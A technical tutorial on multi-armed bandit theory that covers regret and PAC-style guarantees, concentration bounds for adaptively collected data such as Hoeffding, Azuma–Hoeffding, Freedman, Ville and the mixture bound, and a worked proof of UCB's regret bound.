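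A learner can also keep having bad rounds forever. Suppose it plays an action with gap 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best action in all other rounds. There are at most √T perfect squares up to T, so regret is at most √T and average regret tends to zero. Yet round 1,000,000, which is 1,000², is as bad as round 1. This is a special case of a construction by Dann and colleagues, which works for any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly. The learner errs each time the bound has risen by another full gap, so its regret never exceeds the bound even though it never stops making mistakes. Robbins's rule behaves much like this, and still plays B in round 1,000,001 because that round is reserved.

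Regret does not separate a few large gaps from many small ones, and whether this matters depends on the application. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where doctors would want to distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects.

### Counting the bad rounds

An older type of guarantee limits the number of large mistakes rather than their total size. Let N_ε be the number of rounds in an infinite run in which the learner plays an action with a gap above ε. A learner is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if N_ε is below a stated bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The perfect-square learner has infinitely many such rounds for every ε below 1, so it does not meet this standard.

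An (ε, δ)-PAC learner can have linear regret because its guarantee doesn't limit how often it plays actions with gaps smaller than ε. It may settle on an action with gap ε/2 and play it forever. Dann and colleagues note that many such learners are designed to stop learning once they find something good enough. If the allowed number of bad rounds is of order 1/ε², choosing ε to suit a known horizon T gives regret of order T^(2/3) at that horizon, but linear regret if play continues.

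Dann and colleagues propose a guarantee called Uniform-PAC, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε ≤ F(1/ε, ln(1/δ)) for all ε > 0 simultaneously, where F is a polynomial. They define it for episodic tasks with changing states, and the bandit problem is the simplest such task. If the bound holds, N_ε is finite for every ε, so the gap of the chosen action tends to zero.

Uniform-PAC also implies a regret bound. Plot, for each ε, how many of the first T rounds had a gap above ε. A round with gap Δ contributes to this curve for every ε from 0 to Δ, so the area under the curve is R_T. The count can exceed neither T nor F. If gaps are at most 1 and F is C/ε², then for T ≥ C

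R_T ≤ ∫₀¹ min(T, C/ε²) dε = 2√(CT) − C.

With C = 100, this bound is 20√T − 100, which is slightly better than the one used above and holds at all horizons at once. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, uses this conversion to derive a regret bound from every uniform-PAC result it covers.

Common learners fail the stronger test. Many versions of UCB add a margin of order √(ln T/n) to an action's average reward, where T is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has played the action. An action's margin slowly grows while the learner plays other actions, so the learner keeps returning to every action indefinitely. Dann and colleagues replace ln T with ln ln n, so an action's margin changes only when the learner plays it.

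By the argument with A and B, no learner can have both a finite bound on N_ε for small ε and sublinear expected regret on every problem. A Uniform-PAC learner works with a fixed δ, and in the runs where its guarantee fails it may stay with the wrong action permanently, so its expected regret can grow linearly.

Even a learner with a Uniform-PAC guarantee can have a terrible round very late, because the guarantee limits how many bad rounds occur but not when. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, are motivated by clinical trials, where later patients should receive increasingly good treatments. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every round t stays below a stated function of t. For K actions, learners that permanently eliminate an action once they have enough evidence that it is inferior achieve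 a bound of order √(K·ln(Kt/δ)/t). Liu and colleagues also prove that no function shrinking faster than 1/√t works on all problems, and that optimistic, UCB-style learners cannot reach this rate. If the gap in round t is at most c/√t, the regret over T rounds is at most 2c√T, so this guarantee also implies the ordinary regret guarantee.

### Choosing one action from the history

People often want to stop experimenting after T rounds and use a single action from then on. Sublinear regret does not make the last action played a safe choice. For example, the perfect-square learner plays the wrong action in round 1,000,000, because that number is a perfect square.

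A simple remedy is to pick one of the T rounds uniformly at random and use the action from that round. Given the history, the action's expected gap is exactly R_T/T, so by Markov's inequality the chance that its gap exceeds ε is at most R_T/(εT). *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the resulting method, which runs the learner until its expected average regret is below εδ. The randomly chosen action is then within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. If we start from a high-probability bound on regret instead, that bound can fail too. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024), which applies the argument to learning from human feedback, adds the two failure probabilities and obtains a guarantee with probability 1 − 2δ.

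Because of the factor δ, the recipe needs many rounds. With R_T ≤ 20√T, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, average regret must fall to 0.005, which takes 16 million rounds. With few actions, the one the learner has played most often is a better choice. The learner has played it in at least T/K rounds, so its gap is at most K·R_T/T. This choice needs no random draw and adds no failure probability. Under the same regret bound, 160,000 rounds are enough for a gap of at most 0.1 with two actions, and 4 million are enough with ten.

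Gap-dependent regret bounds are harder to convert because they depend on gaps that the learner does not know. They can guarantee a small average regret early on, but the learner cannot tell when to stop. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* notes that the time when average regret falls below εδ is not always a good guide to how many rounds a learner needs to find a near-optimal action.

### Reading sublinearity off an experiment

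*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, October 2026) presents a learner that decides how to check a language model's answers. In each round it picks one of two small models to judge an answer. If the result is uncertain, it uses a reliable grader that costs five to ten times as much. Each round's loss combines the chosen checker's price with its squared error against the truth. The oracle is the single checker with the lowest total loss over the whole stream, whatever order the problems come in.

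Hajihashemi and Shen prove that expected regret is at most

√(2 ln K · (λ²K/q + 1 − λ²) · T),

where K is the number of checkers, λ the weight on accuracy and q the smallest probability with which the learner consults the grader. With two checkers, λ = 1/2 and q = 0.1, for instance, this is 126 after 2,000 rounds, or 0.063 per round. The test streams are about that long: 400 to 600 problems with five answers each in the three datasets for which they plot regret. In all three, cumulative regret rises steeply and then flattens, while for a learner committed to one checker it grows roughly in a straight line. They call the flattening "consistent with" the theorem, which is the right strength of claim.

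The flattening shows that the learner lost less per round late in the stream than early on. Learning would explain that, but the order of the problems may also contribute. The streams alternate between blocks of easy and hard problems, starting with an easy one, and the difference between the two checkers may vary with difficulty. The plot also compares every round with the checker that was best over the whole stream, so its earlier points are not regret at shorter horizons. That regret is measured against the checker that was best up to that point, and it would be as large or larger.

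A more quantitative method plots the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of T. Regret of order T^p appears as a line with slope p, so a slope below 1 means sublinear growth. Huang and Zhou ran their controller 100 times for 100,000 attempts each and fitted a slope of 0.73, compared with the proved exponent of 3/4. A rival method that estimates the system's parameters had a slope of 0.84. The fitted slope is reassuringly close to 3/4, but logarithmic factors make such comparisons imprecise. A factor of ln T adds 1/ln T to the slope, which is still about 0.09 at T = 100,000.

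Regret can also be linear when its measured slope on a log-log plot is below 1. Suppose a learner has two actions with a gap of 0.1 and always chooses at random in 2% of rounds. Half of those choices are wrong, so it loses an average of 0.001 per round. If learning adds another √T, its regret is √T + 0.001·T. The slope is then 0.53 at 3,000 rounds and 0.62 at 100,000, and it doesn't pass 0.95 until about 80 million.

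Short experiments can also mislead in the other direction. Garivier and colleagues prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the learner cannot yet tell the actions apart, and becomes logarithmic only in a final phase that applications often don't reach. One of their simulations has six actions that pay off in 5%, 4%, 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5% of plays, rates typical of online adverts. For these rates, the long-run formula ln T/kl(p, μ⋆), summed over the inferior actions, gives a minimum of about 10,100 plays of those actions in the first 10,000 rounds, which is impossible. In the simulation, regret stays below the formula's lower bound unless T is extremely large.

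The ranking of methods can also change with the horizon T. In the simulations of *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (2016), with two actions and a gap of Δ = 0.2, a method designed to identify the best action did very well at short horizons. The other methods overtook it only once T·Δ² was much larger than 10, which means well beyond 250 rounds.

A plot can't show whether the learner's average reward approaches the oracle's, however long the run. Any curve recorded up to round T could come from a learner that plays the best action forever afterward or from one that plays the worst, and a proof has to rule out the second possibility. An experiment can measure average regret at a horizon of interest, and it can refute a stated bound if clearly more than a fraction δ of runs exceed it.

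## Sub-Gaussian noise and error bounds for data the learner chose

A learner chooses actions using the average rewards it has seen, so a proof of sublinear regret needs a bound on how far an average can be from the true mean. Most proofs get this bound by assuming sub-Gaussian noise. The textbook bound also assumes independent samples, but a learner's samples are not independent because it uses past rewards to choose what to play next.

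### Which noise qualifies

A random variable X is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ.

A large positive λ gives heavy weight to large positive values of X, and a large negative λ does the same for large negative values, so the condition limits both tails. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ satisfies it with equality.

The condition forces the mean of X to be zero. For λ near zero, the left side is about 1 + λ·E[X], while the right side exceeds 1 only by a term of order λ², so a non-zero mean would break the inequality for small λ with the same sign as the mean. The variance is at most σ². If the condition holds for one σ, it holds for any larger one, so a user needs only an upper limit on the scale, but has to know it in advance.

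Bounded noise is also sub-Gaussian. By Hoeffding's lemma, if X has mean zero and always lies in an interval of length 2σ, it is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. Let ψ(λ) = ln E[exp(λX)]. Then ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = E[X] = 0. The second derivative ψ″(λ) equals the variance of X after we reweight its distribution in proportion to exp(λx). The reweighted X still lies within σ of the interval's midpoint, so its variance is at most σ². Therefore ψ″(λ) ≤ σ² for every λ, and integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/2.

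Rewards between 0 and 1 therefore have σ = 1/2, whatever their distribution. This can be pessimistic. For rewards of 0 and 1 with mean p, Lattimore and Szepesvári give the smallest valid scale as

√((1 − 2p)/(2 ln((1 − p)/p))).

For an advert that 1% of visitors click, the smallest valid sub-Gaussian scale is 0.327. The standard deviation is 0.0995, so even this scale overstates the typical noise by a factor of more than three.

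Exponentially distributed waiting times are not sub-Gaussian for any σ. A waiting time with mean 1 exceeds x with probability e^(−x), which shrinks much more slowly than a normal tail, and E[exp(λX)] is infinite once λ reaches 1. The square of a normal variable is not sub-Gaussian for the same reason. Conversely, any mean-zero X with P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ 2·exp(−x²/2) for all x is sub-Gaussian with scale √5. So, up to a constant factor, the definition agrees with the informal description of noise whose tails are no heavier than normal ones.

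### From the definition to the error of an average

The Cramér–Chernoff method turns the definition into a tail bound by applying Markov's inequality to exp(λX) instead of X. For any λ > 0,

P(X ≥ x) = P(exp(λX) ≥ exp(λx)) ≤ E[exp(λX)]·exp(−λx) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2 − λx).

This holds for every positive λ, so we can use the one that makes the right side smallest, λ = x/σ². The result is

P(X ≥ x) ≤ exp(−x²/(2σ²)).

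The same argument applied to −X bounds the lower tail, and by the union bound, P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ 2·exp(−x²/(2σ²)).

Now take n independent samples whose noise has scale σ. For independent variables, the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations, so E[exp(λ(X_1 + … + X_n))] ≤ exp(nλ²σ²/2). The sum of the noise thus has scale σ√n, and the average has scale σ/√n. Setting the two-sided tail bound equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within

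√(2σ²·ln(2/δ)/n)

of the mean. For bounded rewards this is Hoeffding's inequality.

With rewards in [0, 1], n = 100 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error by √(2 × 0.25 × 3.689/100) = 0.136. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 at the same δ takes 738 samples. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 0.224 for 100 samples. The difference grows quickly as δ shrinks. For δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.195 and Chebyshev's gives 1.58, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1.

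The normal approximation from the central limit theorem would give a narrower 0.098 at δ = 0.05, but the theorem describes a limit as n grows and guarantees nothing at n = 100. The approximation's error can be of order 1/√n, and regret proofs often need much smaller failure probabilities, such as 1/T. Lattimore and Szepesvári also warn against the rule of thumb that 30 samples are enough. If each of n rewards is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, then as n grows their sum approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which is far from normal.

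This derivation relies on the noise terms being independent. If they depend on each other in an unknown way, we can conclude only that their scales add, so the sum of n terms may have scale nσ and their average may be no more accurate than a single sample.

### Why a learner's averages are different

Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average of n samples when n is fixed beforehand. In a bandit problem, the number of times the learner has played an action depends on the rewards that action has given.

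Suppose a learner tries an action with mean reward 0.6, where every reward is 0 or 1. If the first reward is 0, it drops the action. If the first reward is 1, it plays the action once more. The final average is 0 with probability 0.4, 1/2 with probability 0.24 and 1 with probability 0.36, so its expected value is 0.48, below the true mean of 0.6. Each reward is a fair draw, but the average is biased because the learner draws again only after a 1, so a first reward of 0 is never averaged with a second one. In the runs where the learner played the action exactly once, the average is always 0. The number of plays therefore depends on the rewards, and once we know the learner played n times, we can't treat the rewards as n independent draws with mean 0.6.

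A learner that drops actions after unlucky rewards tends to underestimate their mean rewards, because it doesn't collect the later rewards that could correct its estimates. Follow-the-leader is an extreme case, since it can drop the best action permanently after a few unlucky rewards.

In the worst case, the naive bound fails with probability one. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and someone checks the average after 1, 100, 10,000, … plays. At each check, Hoeffding's bound with δ = 0.05 lies 2.716 standard errors from the mean, and the average has a 0.66% chance of falling outside it. Earlier plays make up only 1% of the data at the next check, so the checks are almost independent. With infinitely many checks, the average falls outside the bound at some check with probability one. If the learner stops playing the action at the first such failure, the final average violates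 the bound with probability one. The same is true for any δ. The general version, an exercise in Lattimore and Szepesvári, follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. Under this law, the sum of n independent noise terms with variance 1 comes close to √(2n·ln ln n) infinitely often, and this eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

No sensible learner follows that stopping rule, but a proof has to cover whatever rule the learner does follow. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list three earlier works that made a mistake here because their authors did not recognise that a learner's choices depend on its past data: one by Peter Auer (2000), one by Thomas Walsh and colleagues (2009), and one by Lihong Li and colleagues (2010), which proposed a bandit method for recommending news articles.

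A learner can avoid the problem by dividing time into phases, fixing all the plays of a phase before it starts, and estimating the means from that phase's data alone. Given the earlier phases, the number of plays is then fixed and the ordinary bound applies. However, the learner ignores older data when it computes its averages. The other remedies keep all the data and change the bound.

### A union bound over play counts

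We can imagine that the environment draws all of an action's rewards before the first round and puts them in a stack. Whenever the learner plays the action, it takes the reward on top. This changes nothing the learner can observe, but it separates the rewards from the learner's decisions. The average after s plays is the average of the first s rewards in the stack, and for any fixed s those are s independent samples.

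Hoeffding's inequality therefore holds for each s separately. If we give each s from 1 to T a failure probability of δ/T, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all of these averages satisfy

|average of the first s rewards − mean| ≤ √(2σ²·ln(2T/δ)/s)

at once. The learner's actual number of plays is one of these values of s, so the bound covers it no matter how the learner decided when to play. For 100 plays within a horizon of 10,000 rounds, with rewards in [0, 1] and δ = 0.05, the allowed error rises from 0.136 to 0.254.

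If the learner doesn't know T, we can instead assign each s the failure probability δ/(s(s + 1)), as in the earlier time-uniform bounds, which changes ln(2T/δ) to ln(2s(s + 1)/δ). This bound is narrower for rarely played actions. After ten plays it allows an error of 0.648, compared with 0.803 for the version with T = 10,000.

The union bound is loose because it adds up the failure probabilities at all counts, even though failures at nearby counts often coincide. The averages after 100 and 101 plays, for example, are nearly equal, so if one violates its bound, the other probably does too. A technique called peeling groups the counts into ranges whose ends grow geometrically and takes the union bound over ranges instead of individual counts. There are only about ln T ranges, so the ln T under the square root shrinks to about ln ln T. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this growth cannot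 be improved in the worst case.

Some proofs avoid the logarithm because they compare the average with a fixed threshold. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, study a learner with two actions that knows the best mean and the gap Δ, with noise of scale 1. After s plays of the worse action, its average reward exceeds its mean by more than Δ/2 with probability at most exp(−sΔ²/8). These probabilities sum to at most 8/Δ² over all s, so for Δ = 0.1 the average exceeds the midpoint between the two means at no more than 800 play counts in expectation, even in an infinite run. This is the main step in their proof that the learner's expected regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ.

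### Noise that depends on the past

The stack of rewards needs each action to pay independent draws from one fixed distribution. In many problems the noise changes from round to round, perhaps in response to earlier events. The usual assumption is then that the noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian:

E[exp(λη_t) | past] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ.

Here "past" means all earlier actions and rewards together with the current action A_t. Including A_t matters even in simple problems, because the noise distribution can depend on the action. In the ten-round example, the noise was +0.4 or −0.6 for A and +0.5 or −0.5 for B. *Logarithmic Regret for Unconstrained Submodular Maximization Stochastic Bandit* (Zhou, Gaillard and colleagues, 2024) states the assumption in this form and explicitly includes the possibly random process that generates the action.

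Let S_t = η_1 + … + η_t be the sum of the noise. Each noise term has mean zero given the past, so the expected value of S_t given the past is S_(t−1). A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The standard example is the winnings of a gambler who bets on fair coin tosses and can base each stake on earlier tosses but not on the one being bet on.

The Cramér–Chernoff method works for this sum almost unchanged. Everything up to round t − 1 is already settled when η_t arrives, so

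E[exp(λS_t)] = E[exp(λS_(t−1))·E[exp(λη_t) | past]] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)·E[exp(λS_(t−1))].

Repeating this step for rounds t − 1, t − 2 and so on gives E[exp(λS_t)] ≤ exp(tλ²σ²/2), the same bound as for independent noise. Choosing λ = x/(σ²t) as before yields the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality,

P(S_t ≥ x) ≤ exp(−x²/(2σ²t)).

This proves the previous section's bound on total noise. The bound holds even though the learner picks its own actions, because it picks each one before the noise arrives.

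Azuma–Hoeffding alone gives too loose an error bound for a single action. Suppose an action has received 100 of the first 10,000 plays. If we count the noise of the other rounds as zero, the inequality limits the noise in the action's total reward to σ√(2 × 10,000 × ln(2/δ)), which is 136 for σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. Dividing by 100 plays gives an error of 1.36, ten times the 0.136 from earlier, because the bound uses the number of rounds instead of the number of plays. We cannot just substitute the number of plays, because the method requires a λ fixed in advance, and the best λ would then depend on the number of plays, which the learner's data determine.

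A union bound over play counts again solves this. By optional skipping, the noise terms from the rounds where the learner plays the action form a conditionally sub-Gaussian sequence. For each fixed s, Azuma–Hoeffding applies to the first s terms of that sequence and gives the same bound as the stack of rewards, without the stack's independence assumption.

### When the variance is small

Bounds based on σ do not use the variance. For the advert with a 1% click rate, Azuma–Hoeffding with σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05 limits the excess clicks after 10,000 displays to 122. The expected number of clicks is only 100, so the bound still allows an observed rate of 2.2%.

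Freedman's inequality uses the variance instead. Suppose that no noise term exceeds b, and let V_t be the sum of the conditional variances of the first t noise terms, each computed given the past. Then for any fixed v,

P(S_t ≥ x and V_t ≤ v) ≤ exp(−x²/(2v + 2bx/3)).

The proof again uses the Cramér–Chernoff method. If X has mean zero and never exceeds b, then E[exp(λX)] ≤ 1 + λ²·Var(X)·g(λb), where g(u) = (exp(u) − 1 − u)/u². For small λ, g(λb) is close to 1/2, so the variance replaces σ². For moderate x, the bound is close to that for a normal variable with variance v. For large x, the term 2bx/3 dominates and the bound shrinks only exponentially in x.

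If V_t is certain not to exceed v, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

S_t < √(2v·ln(1/δ)) + (2b/3)·ln(1/δ).

For the advert, v is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 and b can be 1, so the bound is 24.4 + 2.0 = 26.4 excess clicks, less than a quarter of 122. The advantage disappears when the variance is near its maximum. With a click rate of 50%, the two main terms are equal, and the extra term makes Freedman's bound slightly wider.

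A learner does not know the variance in advance, but it can estimate it from the same rewards. For n independent rewards in [0, b], the empirical Bernstein inequality in Lattimore and Szepesvári limits the error of the average to

√(2v̂·ln(3/δ)/n) + 3b·ln(3/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where v̂ is the observed variance. If the observed click rate after 10,000 displays is 1%, the error in either direction is at most 0.0041. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0136. The empirical bound assumes a fixed n, so a learner still needs a union bound over play counts or something better.

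### One bound for every round

Something better comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. A supermartingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value, like a gambler's fortune in a casino where no bet is favourable. Ville's inequality states that if the sequence M_0, M_1, M_2, … is a supermartingale that never becomes negative, then for any c > 0

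P(M_t ≥ c for some t) ≤ E[M_0]/c.

For example, a gambler who enters such a casino with $1 and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how cleverly they bet or how long they stay.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the fortune reaches c, or after n rounds if it hasn't. Stopping cannot raise the expected fortune above E[M_0]. The gambler stops with at least c in every run where the fortune reached c by round n, and with at least zero in the others, so c times the probability of reaching c by round n is at most E[M_0]. Letting n go to infinity extends this to all rounds. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single round, so covering all rounds does not weaken the bound.

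To apply this to the noise, fix a number λ and define

M_t(λ) = exp(λS_t − λ²σ²t/2), with M_0(λ) = 1.

In each round, M_t(λ) changes by the factor exp(λη_t − λ²σ²/2). Given the past, this factor has expected value at most 1, which is exactly the conditional sub-Gaussian assumption. So M_t(λ) is a non-negative supermartingale, and with probability at least 1 − δ it stays below 1/δ forever. Taking logarithms and dividing by a positive λ gives

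S_t < ln(1/δ)/λ + λσ²t/2 for all t at once.

The right side is linear in t. We can choose λ so that this line touches the Azuma–Hoeffding bound at one round t₀, where the bound for all rounds equals the bound for that round alone. At any other round t, the bound for all rounds is wider by a factor of (r + 1)/(2√r), where r = t/t₀. This factor is 1.25 at r = 4 and 5.05 at r = 100.

A learner that runs for an unknown time therefore benefits from many lines, each suited to a different period. Peeling divides δ among a finite number of these lines.

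### The mixture bound

The method of mixtures averages over all values of λ. *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2023) traces such mixtures to Darling and Robbins in 1968 and credits Robbins and Siegmund with first using the method to prove tail bounds in 1970.

Ville's inequality needs a λ fixed before the data arrive, but the λ that maximizes the exponent of M_t(λ) is S_t/(σ²t), which depends on the data. The maximum exponent is S_t²/(2σ²t). We can instead take a weighted average of M_t(λ) over all λ, with the weights fixed before the first round. This average should come close to the maximum, because values of λ near the best one dominate the integral. It is also a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, because each M_t(λ) is.

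Choose a number ρ > 0 in advance, and use as weights the density of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(σ²ρ):

f(λ) = σ·√(ρ/(2π))·exp(−λ²σ²ρ/2).

The average is then M_t = ∫ M_t(λ)·f(λ) dλ. The exponents in the integrand add up to λS_t − λ²σ²(t + ρ)/2, and completing the square gives

S_t²/(2σ²(t + ρ)) − (σ²(t + ρ)/2)·(λ − S_t/(σ²(t + ρ)))².

The first term does not contain λ, so its exponential moves outside the integral. The second leaves a normal curve in λ, whose integral is √(2π/(σ²(t + ρ))). Multiplying by the constant in f yields

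M_t = √(ρ/(t + ρ))·exp(S_t²/(2σ²(t + ρ))).

By Ville's inequality, M_t stays below 1/δ in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving M_t < 1/δ for S_t gives the bound

|S_t| ≤ σ·√(2(t + ρ)·ln(√((t + ρ)/ρ)/δ)) for all t at once.

The bound holds for both positive and negative S_t without splitting δ, because the weights include both positive and negative λ. It is the one-dimensional case of a theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The vector version of that theorem applies to rewards that are linear in known features.

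For a single action, we multiply M_t(λ) by the usual factor only in rounds where the learner plays that action, and by 1 in all others. The result is still a supermartingale because the learner picks its action before the noise arrives. The number of plays n then replaces t, and with probability at least 1 − δ the action's average reward lies within

(σ/n)·√(2(n + ρ)·ln(√((n + ρ)/ρ)/δ))

of its mean in every round after its first play. The proof places no restriction on how the learner decides when to play, so the learner may stop after bad luck or keep going until the average looks good.

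### How wide the bounds are

The table gives the largest error that each bound allows for an average of n rewards in [0, 1], with σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed n is included for reference, but it is not valid for data the learner chose.

| Plays | Fixed n | Union bound, T = 10,000 | Union bound, any count | Mixture, ρ = 1 | Mixture, ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
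| 100 | 0.136 | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.164 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0254 | 0.0332 | 0.0195 | 0.0164 |

After 100 plays, the mixture bound with ρ = 1 is 20% wider than the fixed-n bound, while the union bounds are 87% wider. The union bound for any count takes 280 plays to shrink to 0.164, the mixture bound's value after 100. The width matters for regret because a learner usually has to keep playing an inferior action until the error in that action's average is small compared with the gap.

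The best ρ depends on the number of plays n at which we want the mixture bound to be narrow. For δ = 0.05, it is about n/8, which makes the bound at n plays only 12% wider than the fixed-n bound. A poor choice widens the bound only modestly. For example, using ρ = 1 instead of 100 widens it by 19% at 10,000 plays. The guarantee holds for any ρ fixed before we see data.

For very long runs, peeling gives a narrower bound than the mixture because its logarithmic term grows like ln ln n instead of ln n, but its constants delay this advantage. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues take a one-sided peeling bound from a 2008 report by Garivier and Moulines. If we apply it to both sides, with δ = 0.05 in total and the horizon equal to the number of plays, it becomes narrower than the mixture with ρ = 1 only after about 14,000 plays.

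The narrower intervals from the mixture bound also lowered regret in simulations. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared them with intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, using the same UCB-style learner on ten actions. They averaged only ten runs, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 and δ = 0.0001.

Flynn and colleagues tighten the method further by letting the weights depend on the data. The supermartingale argument still works if the learner chooses each round's weights before seeing that round's reward, so the weights can concentrate on values that earlier rewards make plausible. For rewards that are linear in known features, they prove that their intervals are narrower than those of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, and they find the same in experiments.

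A learner with K actions needs the bound to hold for all of them. Replacing δ with δ/K in the argument for each action ensures this, by the union bound. With ten actions and ρ = 1, the error allowed after 100 plays rises from 0.164 to 0.196.

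## The proof for a finite set of actions

The error bounds of the previous section give a regret bound when a learner uses them to choose its actions. The proof for a fixed list of K actions is short, and many later proofs in the field follow the same plan. The first step is to show that, with high probability, every confidence interval contains the true mean, and the second is to bound the regret in those runs by algebra.

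### The upper confidence bound algorithm

Fix the horizon T and the failure probability δ, assume noise that is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, and write

L = ln(2KT/δ).

The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, plays each action once. From then on it computes an upper confidence bound for every action,

average reward so far + σ√(2L/n),

where n is the number of times it has played that action, and it plays the action with the highest bound. The second term is the half-width of a confidence interval around the average. It shrinks as the learner plays the action, so an action can have a high upper bound either because it has paid well or because the learner has rarely tried it.

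Suppose there are ten actions and a million rounds, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, so that L = 19.8. The learner has played action A 900 times with an average reward of 0.60 and action B 100 times with an average of 0.50. The upper bounds are 0.60 + 0.105 = 0.705 for A and 0.50 + 0.315 = 0.815 for B, so the learner prefers B to A despite B's lower average. If B's average stays at 0.50, B's upper bound drops below A's once B has been played 236 times in total, and the learner prefers A again.

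This rule is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". An optimistic choice either turns out well or shows the learner its mistake, because playing an overrated action narrows that action's interval. Optimism makes sense only for a learner that can gather more data. For learners that have only a fixed set of past data, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule, which ranks actions by their lower confidence bounds.

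The lecture notes *bandit theory part i* (2016) trace UCB to Lai and Robbins in 1985, Agrawal in 1995, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer in 2002. Versions of UCB differ mainly in the logarithm under the square root. Some use the logarithm of the current round number, so the learner does not need to know T.

### The good event

The good event is that, in every round, the true mean of every action lies within σ√(2L/n) of its average reward. Its probability follows from the previous section's union bound over play counts. For one action and one fixed play count, the average misses the mean by more than the half-width with probability at most

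2·exp(−L) = δ/(KT).

There are K actions and at most T play counts for each, so the good event has probability at least 1 − δ, however the learner chooses its actions.

Slivkins calls this the "clean event" and points out its main convenience, that the rest of the proof needs no probability. But the constants are usually worse than in a proof that handles the probabilities more carefully.

### How often the learner plays a worse action

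Assume the good event. Suppose that in some round after the first K the learner plays an action a with gap Δ > 0, having played it n times before. Let a⋆ be a best action. Then

μ⋆ ≤ upper bound of a⋆ ≤ upper bound of a ≤ μ(a) + 2σ√(2L/n).

The first inequality holds because a⋆'s interval contains its mean. The second holds because the learner chose a. The third holds because a's average is at most μ(a) + σ√(2L/n), and the upper bound adds the half-width once more. Subtracting μ(a) gives

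Δ ≤ 2σ√(2L/n), and therefore n ≤ 8σ²L/Δ².

The learner can therefore play a again only if it has played a at most 8σ²L/Δ² times before, so it plays a at most 8σ²L/Δ² + 1 times in T rounds.

Regret is the sum over actions of the gap times the number of plays. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ Σ (8σ²L/Δ(a) + Δ(a)),

where the sum runs over the actions with a positive gap. An action with a small gap contributes more to this bound than one with a large gap, because the learner needs many more plays to recognise it and each play is only slightly cheaper. If the gap falls by half, the number of plays rises fourfold, so the contribution doubles.

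In the example with ten actions, suppose nine have a gap of 0.1. With probability at least 95%, the learner plays each of these nine at most 3,962 times, and regret over the million rounds is at most about 3,570, or about 0.0036 per round.

The failure probability δ enters only through L, so a much smaller δ raises the bound only moderately. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 raises L from 19.8 to 30.6 and the bound from 3,570 to about 5,510. Since the smaller δ equals 1/T, the conversion described earlier also bounds expected regret by about 5,510. However, the learner needs δ as an input, so the two bounds apply to slightly different learners.

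### A bound for every gap

The gap-dependent bound is useless when the gaps are tiny. For a bound that holds whatever the gaps are, go back to the inequality Δ(a) ≤ 2σ√(2L/n), which limits the regret of each play after the first. Adding it up over n = 1, 2, 3, … and using the fact that 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, we find that action a contributes at most

Δ(a) + 4σ√(2L·N_T(a)).

The play counts of the K actions add up to T. The sum of their square roots is largest when all the counts are equal, in which case it is K·√(T/K) = √(KT). So, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

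R_T ≤ 4σ√(2KTL) + Σ Δ(a).

In the example, this is about 39,800, or 0.040 per round. Both bounds hold on the same good event, so the smaller one applies.

The factor of 4 is larger than necessary. All plays of an action have the same gap, so we can apply the inequality for the last play to all of them. An action with N plays then contributes at most Δ + 2σ√(2LN), which halves the main term and brings the example down to 19,900. Slivkins uses this argument. The proof with the factor of 4 doesn't rely on an action's gap staying fixed, so it also works where the gap of a choice can change from round to round.

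The table shows which gaps are hard by comparing the gap-dependent bound with the loss of a learner that plays a worse action in every round. It covers the case where all nine worse actions have the same gap.

| Gap of the nine worse actions | Gap-dependent bound | Always playing a worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 718 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,570 | 100,000 |
| 0.02 | 17,800 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 35,700 | 10,000 |
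| 0.001 | 356,500 | 1,000 |

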